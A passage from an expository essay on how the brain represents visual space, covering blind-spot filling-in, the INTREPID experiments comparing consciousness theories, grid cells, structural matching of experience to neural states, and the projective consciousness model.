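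The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran thought the brain does more than this. He showed people several yellow rings, one placed so that its inner edge fell inside the blind spot. That ring looked like a solid yellow disc, and people noticed it at once among the others. The disc probably would not stand out this way if the brain concluded that it was solid only after the person had searched the display.

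Recordings from monkeys support Ramachandran. In 1992 Mario Fiorani and colleagues found cells in the part of V1 that maps the blind spot that responded when a long bar crossed the blind spot of the one open eye, although no receptor could have signalled the middle of the bar. In 2005 Masayuki Matsumoto and Hidehiko Komatsu gradually lengthened a bar across the blind spot from one side. Some cells responded much more strongly once the end of the bar emerged on the far side, which is also when people start to see one continuous bar.

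So the brain does respond to the gap, contrary to the strong form of Dennett's claim. It is less clear whether it fills in the missing part point by point. Many of these cells have receptive fields that reach well beyond the blind spot, so their firing may indicate only that a bar continues from one side to the other. *On The Filling In Of The Visual Blind Spot* (Durgin, Tripathy and Levi, 1995) treats the blind spot as a region of reduced or absent information and reports that completion there resembles the way people perceive partly hidden objects in peripheral vision. When a desk leg passes behind a chair, for instance, we take the leg to be continuous without seeming to see the hidden part.

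Revina and Maus (2020), in *Stronger perceptual filling-in*, note that filling-in normally requires matching elements on opposite sides of the blind spot or all around it. Moving objects are an exception. In *Motion Extrapolation Into the Blind Spot*, observers saw a bar move into the blind spot, which has no receptors, and disappear well inside it. If a bar can appear at a place inside the blind spot, the blind spot must have some extent in experience, though how much it has is a separate question from what fills it.

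### Distances across the blind spot

Someone mending a hole in a map could glue in new paper or pull the edges together. A road across the hole would be unbroken either way, but the road would be shorter if they pulled the edges together.

*Perceived length across the physiological blind spot* (Tripathy, Levi and colleagues, 1995) tested how the cortex represents the area around the blind spot. If the cortex represents opposite edges of the blind spot side by side, every bar that crosses it should look shorter by the same amount. If its representation of the surrounding area also expands to compensate, the error should depend on the bar's length. If the surrounding area keeps its normal position, there should be no error.

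Seven observers compared the lengths of 7- to 14-degree bars shown across the blind spot of one eye with those of bars shown at the same place to the other eye. Every observer's error was below 1 degree, or less than a fifth of the blind spot's height, at every length. If the edges of the blind spot were joined in perception, each bar would have looked more than 5 degrees shorter, so a 7-degree bar would have looked less than 2 degrees long. Observers were also about as precise as they normally are in peripheral vision, where two lengths must differ by about 20 per cent to be told apart.

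These results rule out a large contraction but not a smaller one. The observers received feedback on their answers, so someone who saw the bars as slightly short could have learned to correct for it. The bars also crossed the edges of the blind spot, and filling-in might have restored some of their length along with their missing middles.

The same group then tested the alignment of two dots on opposite sides of the blind spot in *Two-dot alignment across the physiological blind spot* (1996). Abbatecola, 't Hart and colleagues write in *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (2026) that the distortions in both studies were too small to suggest that the visual system stitches the edges of the blind spot together.

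### The INTREPID experiments

Abbatecola and colleagues have designed a new test as part of INTREPID, an adversarial collaboration in which supporters of rival theories agree on experiments and state their predictions in advance. The University of Amsterdam's *INTREPID* page lists Tononi as the lead for integrated information theory and the neuroscientists Karl Friston and Cyriel Pennartz as the leads for active inference and neurorepresentationalism, respectively. The theorists may not change their predictions once an experiment has started, according to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Testing Integrated Information Theory & Predictive Processing Accounts of Consciousness* (2025).

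Participants wear glasses with one red and one green lens, so that a coloured dot is visible to only one eye. They look at a central cross, and an eye tracker ends any trial in which their gaze strays more than 2 degrees from it. Each of the three experiments has 32 participants, and laboratories in Glasgow and Toronto run them in parallel:

- In the distance task, participants see two pairs of dots and choose the pair that looks closer together. One pair has a fixed separation and lies either across the blind spot or above or below it.
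- In the area task, a dashed circle surrounds the blind spot or lies above it. Participants adjust another circle at the centre of gaze until the two areas look equal.
- In the motion task, a dot jumps through four positions beside the blind spot or above it, and participants judge which way its path curves.

None of these shapes touches the blind spot, which should minimize the effect of filling-in on the result. The researchers measure both bias and precision. If dots 10 degrees apart across the blind spot look as far apart as dots 9 degrees apart elsewhere, the bias is a contraction of 1 degree. Precision is how reliably people detect small differences from the separation that looks equal.

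Integrated information theory predicts contraction, because Haun and Tononi measure a distance by the number of spots it includes. V1 has less tissue for the blind spot than for an ordinary region, so it should support fewer spots there, and dots on either side should look closer together. The neurons in that tissue matter even when they are silent, because the cause-effect structure depends on what they could do as well as on what they are doing. (Another INTREPID experiment will test this more directly by silencing neurons in mice during a visual task.)

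One step in this derivation is doubtful. The experiments with peripheral discs suggest that having less cortex does not generally mean experiencing much less space. Whatever corrects for magnification elsewhere in V1 could also correct for the blind spot.

According to active inference, the brain maintains a model of what causes its sensory signals, and people reduce their uncertainty by moving their eyes and attention. The model represents the geometry of the scene, not the layout of nerve fibres, so a gap in the fibres should not bias people's estimates of distance. But the gap leaves them with less information, so their estimates should vary more.

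According to neurorepresentationalism, the experience of extension comes from combining vision with other signals, such as those about the position of the eyes and head. Much of this happens in cortical areas beyond V1. For dots on either side of the blind spot, the brain can use incomplete information along the straight line between them and complete information along routes around it. One simple way to write this is

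D = wT + (1 − w)A,

where D is the apparent distance, T is the estimate from the line through the blind spot, A is the estimate from the routes around it, and w is the weight given to T. If T is 4 degrees too short and w is 0.1, the dots will look 0.4 degrees too close together. If the brain ignores T, they will look the right distance apart.

| Theory | Apparent distance, blind-spot eye | Apparent distance, other eye | Precision, blind-spot eye |
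|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated information theory | Shorter (medium confidence) | Shorter (low) | Lower (medium) |
| Active inference | Unchanged (medium) | Unchanged (high) | Lower (medium) |
| Neurorepresentationalism | Unchanged or slightly shorter (high) | Unchanged (medium) | Unchanged or lower (medium) |

The supporters of integrated information theory base their prediction of lower precision on general considerations about perception, not on the theory itself. All three theories allow lower precision, so finding it would do little to distinguish them, and the test depends mainly on bias.

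Abbatecola and colleagues expected results by the end of 2025, but none appear to be public as of early December 2026.

### What the blind-spot results could show

None of the theories specifies how large the contraction should be. Neurorepresentationalism allows a "modest" contraction, which its supporters define as one that reaches modest statistical significance. This is a poor definition because a contraction of the same size becomes more statistically significant as the number of participants grows.

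The missing sizes affect how much the result can support each theory. Corcoran, Haun and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness*, discuss combining results from all the experiments into a quantitative measure of the evidence for each theory. A theory gets less credit for a correct prediction in this calculation if it spread its predictions over many possible results.

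Suppose that the measured contraction has a standard error of half a degree, that active inference predicts exactly no contraction, and that integrated information theory treats any contraction from 0 to 5 degrees as equally probable. A measured contraction of half a degree would then favour active inference by almost 3 to 1, even though integrated information theory predicts contraction and active inference does not. A measured contraction of one degree would favour integrated information theory, but by less than 2 to 1. If the theory predicted a narrower range around one degree, the same result would favour it much more strongly.

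Supporters of integrated information theory also expect some contraction in the other eye, because the two eyes' views seem to share one space. This makes the test harder to interpret, since the other eye sees normally at the same place and is therefore the best control. If both eyes show the same contraction, researchers will have to rely on comparisons with places above and below the blind spot. But V1's magnification differs between directions from the centre of gaze, so the contraction could be an ordinary difference between parts of the visual field.

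A clear contraction confined to the blind-spot eye would be strong evidence against active inference's prediction. But it would not show that experience is a cause-effect structure, because a brain that used V1's signals to estimate distance could also make errors where V1's wiring is unusual. Neurorepresentationalism already allows for small errors of this kind.

If there is no contraction, supporters of integrated information theory could argue that the brain has compensated for the blind spot. People have blind spots from birth, and objects pass across them all the time, so the brain may have gradually adjusted the connections around the blind spot until distances across it looked right. On that view, the adjusted wiring would specify as much space as ordinary wiring does, and the difference the experiment was meant to test would no longer exist.

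This defence is plausible. Corcoran and colleagues distinguish predictions that test a theory's core from those that test auxiliary assumptions, and the link between less tissue and less space looks like an auxiliary assumption. Giving it up would leave the core intact. But if the theory is compatible with both contraction and its absence, neither result can support it much. To make the defence convincing, its supporters would need anatomical evidence of the adjustment or a calculation of how much space the adjusted wiring should produce.

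### Patients with damaged visual cortex

Adults who lose part of their visual cortex may develop a scotoma (a blind region in the visual field) in the same place in both eyes. Patients are generally unaware of it in the first hours and days, when they have had less time to adjust to it than everyone has had with the blind spot.

*Protocol for measuring the effects of cortical scotoma on visual space perception* (Haun, Monai and colleagues, 2026) describes INTREPID's test of such patients. According to integrated information theory, destroying part of the visual cortex removes the corresponding part of experienced space rather than leaving it blank or blurred, so distances across the missing part should shrink. According to active inference, patients keep all of visual space but no longer see stimuli in part of it, so distances should stay the same. Neurorepresentationalism again allows either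 no contraction or a small one.

The researchers first use a flickering checkerboard to find the edges of the scotoma. They then choose three positions on each side of it where the patient sees clearly, and show dots at some of these positions for 416 milliseconds. Another set of dots appears in the intact half of the visual field, and the patient chooses the set that covers more space. If the scotoma is a hole with sight all around it, the patient also compares the sizes of closed outlines, one of which surrounds the hole. Such holes are the best cases for integrated information theory, because they should change both the amount of experienced space and how its parts connect.

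The probability that the patient judges the comparison dots to be more spread out is

P = γ + (1 − 2γ) / (1 + exp(−β(δ − δ₀))),

where δ is the separation of the comparison dots relative to the original ones. The value δ₀ is the separation at which both sets look equal, β measures precision, and γ allows for lapses such as pressing the wrong button. If δ₀ is 0.8, dots across the scotoma look as far apart as comparison dots with only 80 per cent of their separation. Integrated information theory therefore predicts a δ₀ below 1, and active inference predicts 1.

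Each of the two research groups aims to test 24 patients. Because scotomas differ so much, the researchers will judge whether each patient shows a contraction and then count the patients who do. Contraction in most patients would favour integrated information theory, contraction in few or none would favour active inference, and a mixture would fit neurorepresentationalism best.

This plan requires precise measurements from each person. From simulations of 300 trials, Haun and colleagues calculate that they would detect a 6.3 per cent shift in 95 per cent of cases. That is right if any estimate in the correct direction counts as detection. With the usual 5 per cent limit on false alarms, they would detect a shift that size only about half the time, and only shifts of about 12.5 per cent or more would be detected in 95 per cent of cases. Even if every patient had a small contraction, the results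 could therefore show the mixed pattern that favours neurorepresentationalism.

There is already some evidence of contraction. In the "thin man" phenomenon, things that span a scotoma look compressed. Haun and colleagues know of only one earlier attempt to assess the apparent extent of space across a cortical scotoma, and it involved two patients and a single arrangement of vertical lines. They also mention that artificial scotomas can briefly distort space for people with normal sight. Those people have no damaged cortex, so contraction in patients could come from the loss of signals that normally arrive through the damaged area, rather than the loss of a grid. The researchers were still collecting data from patients when they submitted the protocol, which appeared in November 2026.

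### Shrinking a distance by training

Song, Haun and Tononi (2017), in *Plasticity in the Structure of Visual Space*, tried to change cortical connections in healthy people within a few minutes. They hypothesized that two places look closer together when the neurons that represent them have stronger sideways connections. They used a learning rule associated with the psychologist Donald Hebb, by which connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons are active together.

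Thirty adults looked straight ahead while two tiny dots, one above the other, flashed together on the right 275 times in two minutes. Similar flashing had strengthened sideways connections in the visual cortex of cats. One dot was in the upper half of the visual field and the other in the lower half, because V1 is the only early visual area in which the maps of the two halves adjoin. Before and after training, participants judged whether a pair of dots on the right looked farther apart than a pair on the left.

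Song and colleagues trained each person with seven separations, from 3.2 to 5.6 degrees. The effect should be largest at an intermediate separation, because dots too close together would excite overlapping groups of neurons, while dots too far apart would excite groups with few connections between them. On average, apparent distance shrank most at 4.4 degrees, by 3.5 per cent. When they aligned the results to the separation at which each person's contraction was largest, the contraction was 7.2 per cent at that separation and 2.6 per cent at separations 0.4 degrees away.

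The larger figure probably exaggerates the effect, because choosing each person's best separation from the same data used to measure it also selects favourable random errors. If seven measurements had the same true value and random errors with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the highest would be about 5.4 points too high on average. Song and colleagues fitted a smooth curve before choosing, which should reduce this bias but cannot remove it. The safer figure, 3.5 per cent, amounts to about 0.15 degrees.

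The apparent distances between dots slightly outside the trained places also shrank, by 4.2 and 3.6 per cent after training at the best separation. This makes a figural after-effect of the kind Köhler studied an unlikely explanation, because it would have made these dots seem to move outwards, increasing the apparent distance between them.

Song and colleagues could not measure connections in people's brains, and they acknowledge that the flashes may instead have changed how V1's neurons respond to signals from the eyes, or altered attention and feedback from other areas. They argue that such changes would not produce a peak at an intermediate separation, but the evidence for the peak (p = 0.010) is weaker than the evidence that training had some effect (p < 0.000001). Song and colleagues also cite an experiment in which looking at a large field of random dots made dot pairs look closer together,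 so contraction can follow visual exposure without two synchronised points. The dots in the main experiment always flashed together, and flashing them alternately the same number of times would have helped show whether the synchrony mattered.

The result is also hard to reconcile with the blind-spot prediction. If stronger connections bring two places closer together in experience, weaker ones should move them apart. The unusual wiring at the blind spot could then make distances across it look longer, unless the smaller amount of cortex shortens them more. Haun and Tononi's later definition of distance does not resolve this, because it does not directly refer to connection strength.

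The *Visual space perception* page of the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics describes a follow-up with Haun and Tononi that combines similar training with brain imaging, but it gives no results. Imaging might show whether the training changes connections between the two groups of neurons. But stronger connections would also change how the neurons fire when the dots appear, so a theory that bases experience on firing could also explain the contraction. To test integrated information theory's more distinctive claim, researchers would need to change the connections while the neurons fire as they did before, and check whether the dots still look closer together.

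## Matching relations among experiences to relations among neural states

Integrated information theory links the spatial form of experience to particular connections between neurons. A weaker inference requires only a second-order correspondence, in which differences among experiences match differences among brain states. Researchers can look for this correspondence without deciding what the substrate of experience is made of.

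Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman applied the idea in an experiment in 1970. They asked people to compare the shapes of 15 US states in 105 pairs, from the names alone and from drawn outlines. The two sets of judgements agreed closely. Shepard and Chipman argued that the internal representation of a square need not be square, but should be more closely related to that of a rectangle than to that of, say, a green flash.

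### Comparing two tables

Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021), in *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*, propose that the substrate of a family of experiences, such as colours, must preserve the similarities and differences among those experiences. This requirement distinguishes the substrate from some other correlates. A brain area that fails to meet it may still contribute to the experiences, but it is not their substrate.

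Psychologists call a family of experiences arranged by similarity a quality space. The solid in which similar colours lie close together is the best-known example. Fleming and Shea (2024), in *Quality space computations for consciousness*, describe how researchers compare such a space with the brain:

1. People judge how different each pair of stimuli looks, or pick the odd one out of three. The results fill a table of judged differences.
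2. The researchers record the pattern of activity that each stimulus produces in some part of the brain. They calculate how much each pair of patterns differs, which gives a second table.
3. They correlate the entries of the two tables.

Fink and colleagues use the example of a 2009 study in which Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger scanned people's brains while showing them eight equally light colours, evenly spaced around a circle of hues. In V4, one of the later visual areas, the activity patterns formed a closed loop in the same order as the hues, so the pattern for red was more like the pattern for orange than the pattern for green. The patterns in V1 formed no such loop, although an algorithm could identify the colours even better from V1 than from V4. For a match, the patterns must be not only distinguishable but also different by the right amounts. Fink and colleagues conclude that V4 is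 a better candidate than V1 for the substrate of colour experience.

The method is harder to apply to space, because almost any part of the visual system that registers position, even the retina, will produce a table resembling people's judgements. Illusions provide better tests, as they did for V1's map. Fink and colleagues acknowledge that several areas may pass the test, and that a very simple structure, such as the contrast between feeling up and feeling down, might have a match anywhere in the brain.

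A quality space relates kinds of experience that may occur at different times. Fink and colleagues distinguish it from the order within a single scene, which mattered to Köhler. Even if a brain had suitably ordered patterns for points on the left, in the middle and on the right, we would still need to know how it combines those patterns when all three points are in view.

Fleming and Shea consider two views of how relations enter an experience. On the modest view, people experience only relations among things that are currently part of their experience. On the bolder view, the whole range of possible experiences affects each one, so a single star would look different to someone who could never see anything to its left. To test the bolder view, an experimenter could change the range of activity available to a brain area and then produce the same pattern of activity as before. If the star looked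 different, the bolder view would be right.

Fleming and Shea think Song's training experiment offers some support for the bolder view, but the modest view can explain the result too if the training changed how the neurons fired.

Neither view requires the claim that an experience is nothing more than its relations to other experiences. Negro (2025) argues against that claim in *Three arguments against metaphysical structuralism in consciousness research*, and Fleming and Shea stress that researchers can use the tables without accepting it. Someone who thinks redness has a quality of its own can still agree that red looks more like orange than like green, and look for a brain area whose activity has the same order.

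### Three positions and three scattered neurons

Suppose that a light can appear at three evenly spaced positions on a horizontal line. Someone judges each neighbouring pair of positions to be 1 unit apart and the two ends to be 2 units apart. Three neurons in different parts of the cortex respond at these rates, in impulses per second:

| Position of the light | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
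| Left | 10 | 40 | 15 |
| Middle | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Right | 30 | 20 | 25 |

A common measure of the difference between two patterns, a and b, is

D = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + (a₃ − b₃)²).

For left and middle this is √(100 + 100 + 25), or 15. The other pairs work the same way:

| Pair of positions | Judged difference | Neural difference |
|---|---|---|
| Left and middle | 1 | 15 |
| Middle and right | 1 | 15 |
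| Left and right | 2 | 30 |

Each neural difference is 15 times the judged difference, so the correlation is perfect. The calculation does not use the positions of the neurons, so the second table would be the same if they formed a triangle or were in opposite hemispheres.

The table would also be the same if the patterns produced by the left and right lights were swapped. The two tables therefore cannot establish which end of the neural order goes with the experience of left. Adding positions rules out more incorrect pairings but does not remove this ambiguity. Ten evenly spaced positions on a line can be paired with ten patterns in 3,628,800 ways, and two mirror-image pairings will always fit equally well. For the four corners of a square, eight pairings fit, because a square can also be rotated. Researchers could add other relations to the tables, such as which hand the person would use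 to reach for the light, but a reversal that also swapped the hands would still fit.

Correlation can also hide a difference in shape. Suppose the rates for the right light were 30, 35 and 10. This pattern would still differ from the middle pattern by 15, but from the left pattern by only 21.2. If we plot the three patterns in a space with one axis for each neuron, the path from left to right turns a right angle at the middle. The correlation is still perfect, because the neighbouring pairs have equal differences and the remaining pair has a larger one. So a high correlation does not establish that a straight edge has a straight counterpart, even in the abstract space of firing rates. To establish that, researchers would have to compare the proportions of the differences and justify how they measure neural difference.

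### A flat floor and a torus

Grid cells illustrate the difference between a space and its neural code. These neurons, in and around the entorhinal cortex near the hippocampus, track where an animal is. (They are unrelated to the grids of connected neurons in integrated information theory.) Each cell fires at many places on the floor, and these places form a regular hexagonal pattern. The patterns of cells in the same group, or module, have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another.

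When a rat walks one full spacing along the pattern, the whole module returns to the state it started in. *Hexagons all the way down*, a modelling study, describes the smallest patch of floor that repeats. One such patch, with its opposite edges joined, is enough to map the module's states. Joining one pair of edges makes a tube, and joining the tube's ends makes a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

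Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues found this shape in recordings from three rats (*Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, 2022). They studied six modules of 66 to 189 cells each while the rats searched for food crumbs in a square box 1.5 metres wide. The cells' firing rates at any moment define a point in a space with one axis per cell. The researchers reduced this space to six axes, placed a ball around each point, and gradually enlarged the balls until they merged, noting which holes in the resulting shape lasted longest. A torus is a single connected piece with two independent loops and an enclosed cavity. In all six modules, these features lasted longer than any feature in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

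A square floor has no such loops or cavity, so Gardner and colleagues conclude that the cells did not simply take on the shape of the space they encode. The torus also appeared when the rats ran on a wheel-shaped track, even though the individual cells' patterns became less regular. It persisted in five of the six modules during REM sleep, the stage in which people have their most vivid dreams, and in four during slow-wave sleep. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports the same shape in mice running on a wheel with their heads fixed, although they ran in only one dimension.

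Gardner and colleagues attribute the shape mainly to the connections within the network. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) argue that rhythms in the cells' activity also play a key part.

We do not know how a floor seems to a rat, but if two places one spacing apart seem different to it, a single module cannot be the substrate of that difference, because the module is in the same state at both places. Fink and colleagues allow one experience to correspond to many neural states, but not one neural state to correspond to many experiences. Several modules together could distinguish more places. Along one direction, two modules with spacings of 50 and 70 centimetres would return to the same combined state only every 350 centimetres.

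The torus refutes the general idea that a system can represent a space only through states with the same overall shape. It does not refute the structural constraint, because grid cells encode where the animal is, not how its surroundings look from there. A theorist who infers a flat set of neural states from a flat experience must therefore mean the substrate of that experience, not just any part of the brain that deals with space. Even a match would not be enough to identify the substrate. People often report no experience when woken from slow-wave sleep, so if rats are similar, an orderly set of spatial states can exist without any experience of space.

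### Three dimensions from unlabelled signals

A brain can also discover that its surroundings have three dimensions without having a three-dimensional layout inside it. In *Is There Something Out There?*, Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003) simulated an organism whose brain was connected arbitrarily to its sensors and muscles. The signals were unlabeled, and the brain started with no information about space. By comparing its motor commands with the sensory signals that came back, it could still work out the number of independent ways to move rigidly through its surroundings.

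The procedure relies on movements that cancel a change in the environment. The Neurorobotics Project's *Inferring Space from Sensorimotor Dependencies* gives the example of an object that moves a metre away and so looks smaller. If the observer walks a metre forward, the object looks as it did before. The number of independent changes that the organism can cancel is

d = p + e − b.

Here p is the number of independent ways sensory signals can vary when only the body moves, e is the number when only the environment changes, and b is the number when both change. Variations that either the body or the environment could cause are counted in both p and e, so p + e − b is the number of these shared variations.

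In a later simulation, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues, in *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, used a virtual rat's head surrounded by nine lights. The head had 80 light-sensitive cells, two ears and eight whiskers. The researchers randomly mixed these 90 signals into 300 inputs, and the algorithm controlled the head through 300 outputs, also mixed at random. It found 14 independent variations from moving the body and 27 from moving the lights, three for each light. With both moving it found 35. The calculation gives

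14 + 27 − 35 = 6.

A rigid object in n-dimensional space can move in n(n + 1)/2 independent ways. Six independent ways therefore correspond to three dimensions, where the object can slide in three directions and turn about three axes. In two dimensions, there would be three independent ways to move.

Not every change that a body can cancel is spatial. If a light becomes brighter, the pupil can shrink until the same amount of light reaches the retina. *Learning agent's spatial configuration from sensorimotor invariants* (2018) notes that pupil control could therefore add a degree of freedom that has nothing to do with space. This did not happen with the virtual rat, which could adjust its pupils, because the lights around it only moved. The paper suggests counting only changes that both the organism and the objects around it can undergo, such as displacements.

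Scrambling the signals does not change the result as long as it preserves their information, because a movement that restores the original signals also restores the scrambled ones. The number of dimensions a brain can discover therefore does not depend on how it arranges or encodes its signals. The simulation does not show that people learn about space this way, or that an algorithm that finds three dimensions experiences anything.

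### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a problem for Bertrand Russell's view that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. He argued that if we know only that some relation gives the world a certain structure, we know almost nothing except how many things there are. In *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, Kleiner argues that the same problem threatens theories that match experiences to structures.

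Someone could pair each of five points along the edge of a desk with one of five pebbles in a bag, then define a relation called "betwixt" so that one pebble is betwixt two others whenever its point is between theirs. The pebbles would then have the same structure as the points, however they lay in the bag. In the same way, a theorist could define relations over any large enough set of brain states to match the relations in someone's experience. Without some restriction on which relations count, a theorist who claims that such a match exists is claiming only that the brain has enough states.

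Comparing tables is less vulnerable to Newman's problem, because researchers normally choose a measure of neural difference before they know whether the tables will match. V1 failed the test for colour by such a measure. The problem partly returns if researchers keep trying different measures and groups of cells until they find a match.

A more principled reply is that only relations the brain uses should count. *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) develops this restriction for theories of what representations are about. In the example with three neurons, suppose another circuit subtracts the rate of neuron 2 from the rate of neuron 1. The results for left, middle and right are −30, −10 and 10. If the circuit moves the eyes 1 unit for every difference of 20 between results, it will move them 1 unit between neighbouring positions and 2 units from end to end. The relations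 among the firing rates now guide behaviour, and interfering with neuron 1 would make the eyes miss their target. By contrast, the fact that one pebble lies between two others has no effects. Köhler's principle included a similar restriction, since it required actual influences among brain processes.

This reply rules out relations that a theorist has invented, but it does not pick out the ones that matter for experience. The midbrain maps that help control the eyes, for instance, can only indirectly affect what people see. A relation may have to be useful to the brain before it can give experience its spatial form, but many useful relations may not do so.

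Kleiner describes another reply, from Holger Lyre, that the sense organs carry certain spatial and temporal relations from the world into the nervous system, so these relations would be real and not invented by the theorist. Kleiner's own solution concerns how the experience is described. A mathematical relation belongs to an experience only if some experienced relation is preserved under exactly the same changes. For instance, if the middle of three points moves past the one on its right, it must no longer look like it is between the other two.

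This method gives the structure of experience real content, but Kleiner admits that it has a limit. If a structure is so irregular that every part has a unique role, no change preserves it. Adding more relations does not alter this, so the method cannot distinguish the richer structures from the original. It also does not specify which relations in the brain should match the experienced ones, so we still need a restriction such as use.

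### Which substrates remain

Requiring the relations to match excludes some candidates. A substrate must have at least as many distinguishable states as there are experiences to explain, and those states must differ from one another in the same pattern as the experiences do. V1 seems to fail for colour, and a single module of grid cells would fail for places more than one spacing apart. Counting only relations that the brain uses excludes more candidates, including patterns that an algorithm can detect but no other part of the brain responds to.

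The requirement cannot distinguish two materials with the same organisation. Imagine replacing every neuron in someone's brain with a device made of something else, which sends the same signals whenever it receives the same inputs. Each pattern of activity in the neurons then has a counterpart in the devices. If D is the difference between two of the old patterns and D* is the difference between their counterparts,

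D* = kD

for every pair, where k is a constant that depends only on the units of measurement. Multiplying all the entries in a table by k leaves its correlation with the judged differences unchanged, so the devices pass the test if the neurons do. The judged differences would not change either, because the same signals would reach the muscles with which the person gives their answers. It makes no difference whether we count all relations or only those the system uses, since the devices would use the same ones.

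The same reasoning applies to a field or a wave whose states have the same relations and the same effects on the rest of the brain. If the organisation is the same, the straight look of a desk's edge is equally probable whether only neurons or only fields can produce experience, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A difference between the materials would matter only if it altered the organisation, for instance because one material could distinguish close positions and the other could not. The argument would then depend on measurements of how precisely each material can store a position.

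## Projective geometry and a proposed wave in the thalamus

The projective consciousness model, which David Rudrauf and colleagues introduced in 2017, describes the geometry of experience without specifying what material produces it. Robert Worden adopted its geometry but drew a much stronger conclusion, that experience comes from a wave in the thalamus and not from neurons.

### A computation without a material

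Rudrauf's model starts from the fact that we always experience a scene from some point of view. *The Projective Consciousness Model and Phenomenal Selfhood* (Williford, Bennequin and colleagues, 2018) describes the model as a geometry of viewpoints combined with active inference, one of the theories that INTREPID is testing. On this account, the brain holds an unconscious model of the objects around it and produces an experience by applying a projective transform, which lays the scene out from one point of view. The transform changes when someone moves or imagines how the room looks from the doorway.

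Take a plan of the scene with the observer at (0, 0), x metres to the side and z metres ahead. One projective transform is

(x, z) → (x, z) / (1 + z/10).

The transform that Erkelens fitted to Blumenfeld's alleys, with v set to 10 metres, moves the points (1, 0), (2, 10) and (3, 20) to (1, 0), (1, 5) and (1, 6.67). The original points lie on a straight line that drifts to the right, and the new ones lie on a straight line pointing directly ahead. The transform does not keep distances in proportion, so the middle point starts halfway along its line and ends three quarters of the way along. A point a kilometre ahead moves to 9.9 metres, and no point ahead moves beyond 10.

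To apply a projective transformation in three dimensions, a computer gives each point a fourth coordinate, equal to 1, multiplies the four numbers by a four-by-four matrix, and divides the first three results by the last. Rudrauf, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues (2023) state in *The Projective Consciousness Model* that they model experience "irrespective of consciousness's physical underpinnings". Neurons or a chip could do the multiplication, and the group has run versions of the model in small robots and virtual people. The inference therefore goes from having a point of view to a kind of computation, without identifying the physical mechanism that performs it.

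The group also argues that this geometry would be useful to a brain. In a simulation, agents searched for an object whose position was uncertain. Agents with a projective inner space moved towards the object, while those with a Euclidean one did not. In a projective space, things grow as the agent approaches, and the agent expects to learn more from them. This is a reason for a brain to use projective geometry, but any other rule that rewarded a closer look would produce the same behaviour.

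According to the review *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, the model treats features such as perspective both as axioms and as things to explain. A feature assumed as an axiom can't also count as a successful prediction, so the model needs other evidence. Its supporters have looked for it in the old puzzle of why the moon looks larger near the horizon.

### Why the moon looks larger near the horizon

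The moon takes up about half a degree of the visual field wherever it is in the sky, but most people see it as larger when it is low. A common explanation is that the brain takes the low moon to be farther away, and a farther object has to be larger to fill the same angle. But people more often say that the low moon looks closer as well as larger.

Rudrauf, Bennequin and Williford (2018), in *The Moon Illusion explained by the Projective Consciousness Model*, avoid this conflict by proposing that the brain determines the moon's size first and then infers its distance. In their model, the brain selects the transform that makes best use of the information in view. Five points specify this transform: the observer's own position, three points infinitely far away (ahead, to the side and overhead), and a point within the scene that controls how widely the transform spreads its coverage.

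When the moon is low, most of the useful detail is in a narrow band of hills and buildings, so the transform covers a narrower angle and the moon takes up a larger share of it. When the moon is high in an empty sky, the transform covers a wider angle and the moon's share shrinks. If 30 degrees of sky had the same experienced width under one transform as 40 degrees had under another, the moon would look a third wider under the first. Most people then conclude that the moon must be near because it looks so large.

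The researchers tested this with six people in virtual reality. Participants adjusted a moon just above the horizon until it matched another at a height of 10 to 70 degrees. Higher moons looked smaller when a landscape was in view, but not when it was absent. *Action of the Euclidean versus projective group on an agent’s internal space* lists such effects of context among the model's falsifiable predictions. But theories based on distance also predict that the illusion depends on the landscape, because the landscape makes the horizon look far away.

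The model's curve fitted the average results better than a straight line did. But the researchers had fitted two numbers separately to each person before averaging, and the comparison counted them only once instead of once per person. The virtual moons were also nearly 3 degrees wide, about six times the width of the real one.

A more distinctive prediction is that moons can look slightly oval. Four of the five people who judged shape reported this for some moons placed off to the side, though not consistently. But in another version of the model, preserving shapes takes priority and the moon stays round, so neither result could refute the model.

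Even if the account is right, it does not identify what performs the computation. Rudrauf and colleagues suggest that grid cells might be involved, but their explanation of the moon illusion would be the same if other cells performed the computation.

### Storing a room in a wave

Worden proposes that the brain stores the position of each object as a plane wave, one whose crests form flat parallel sheets. The wave crosses the thalamus in the direction in which the object lies, and its wavelength stands for the object's distance. If **k** is an arrow pointing the way the wave travels, with a length of 1 divided by the wavelength, the object's position is

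**r** = c**k**,

where c is a constant. More distant objects have shorter waves.

Suppose the wave fills a region 20 millimetres across and cannot be shorter than 0.4 millimetres. Very distant objects would then need waves shorter than this limit, so the brain first applies a projective transform to bring them closer. The transform above moves an infinitely distant object straight ahead to 10, where it gets the shortest wave. An object 10 metres ahead moves to 5 and gets a wave of 0.8 millimetres, while one at 20 metres gets a wave of 0.6 millimetres. All these waves pass through the same tissue and add together.

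A Fourier transform recovers the layout from the combined wave. It detects an object in a given position by multiplying the combined wave at every point by a wave with the matching direction and wavelength, then adding up the products. If the combined wave contains that component, the products reinforce one another. Otherwise, the positive and negative products nearly cancel. Repeating this for every direction and wavelength gives a map of where everything is. A hologram stores a scene in a similar way.

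On this theory, neurons maintain the wave and use it as a short-term memory. Each neuron has many contacts spread through the thalamus in a wave-like pattern, so it picks up and can strengthen only a narrow range of waves. Experience comes only from the wave, not from the firing of neurons, so everything we experience must have a place in one space. Worden accepts this, and locates verbal thoughts inside the head, as imagined sounds, and emotions in the body. He describes imagined objects as pale ghosts superimposed on the real scene.

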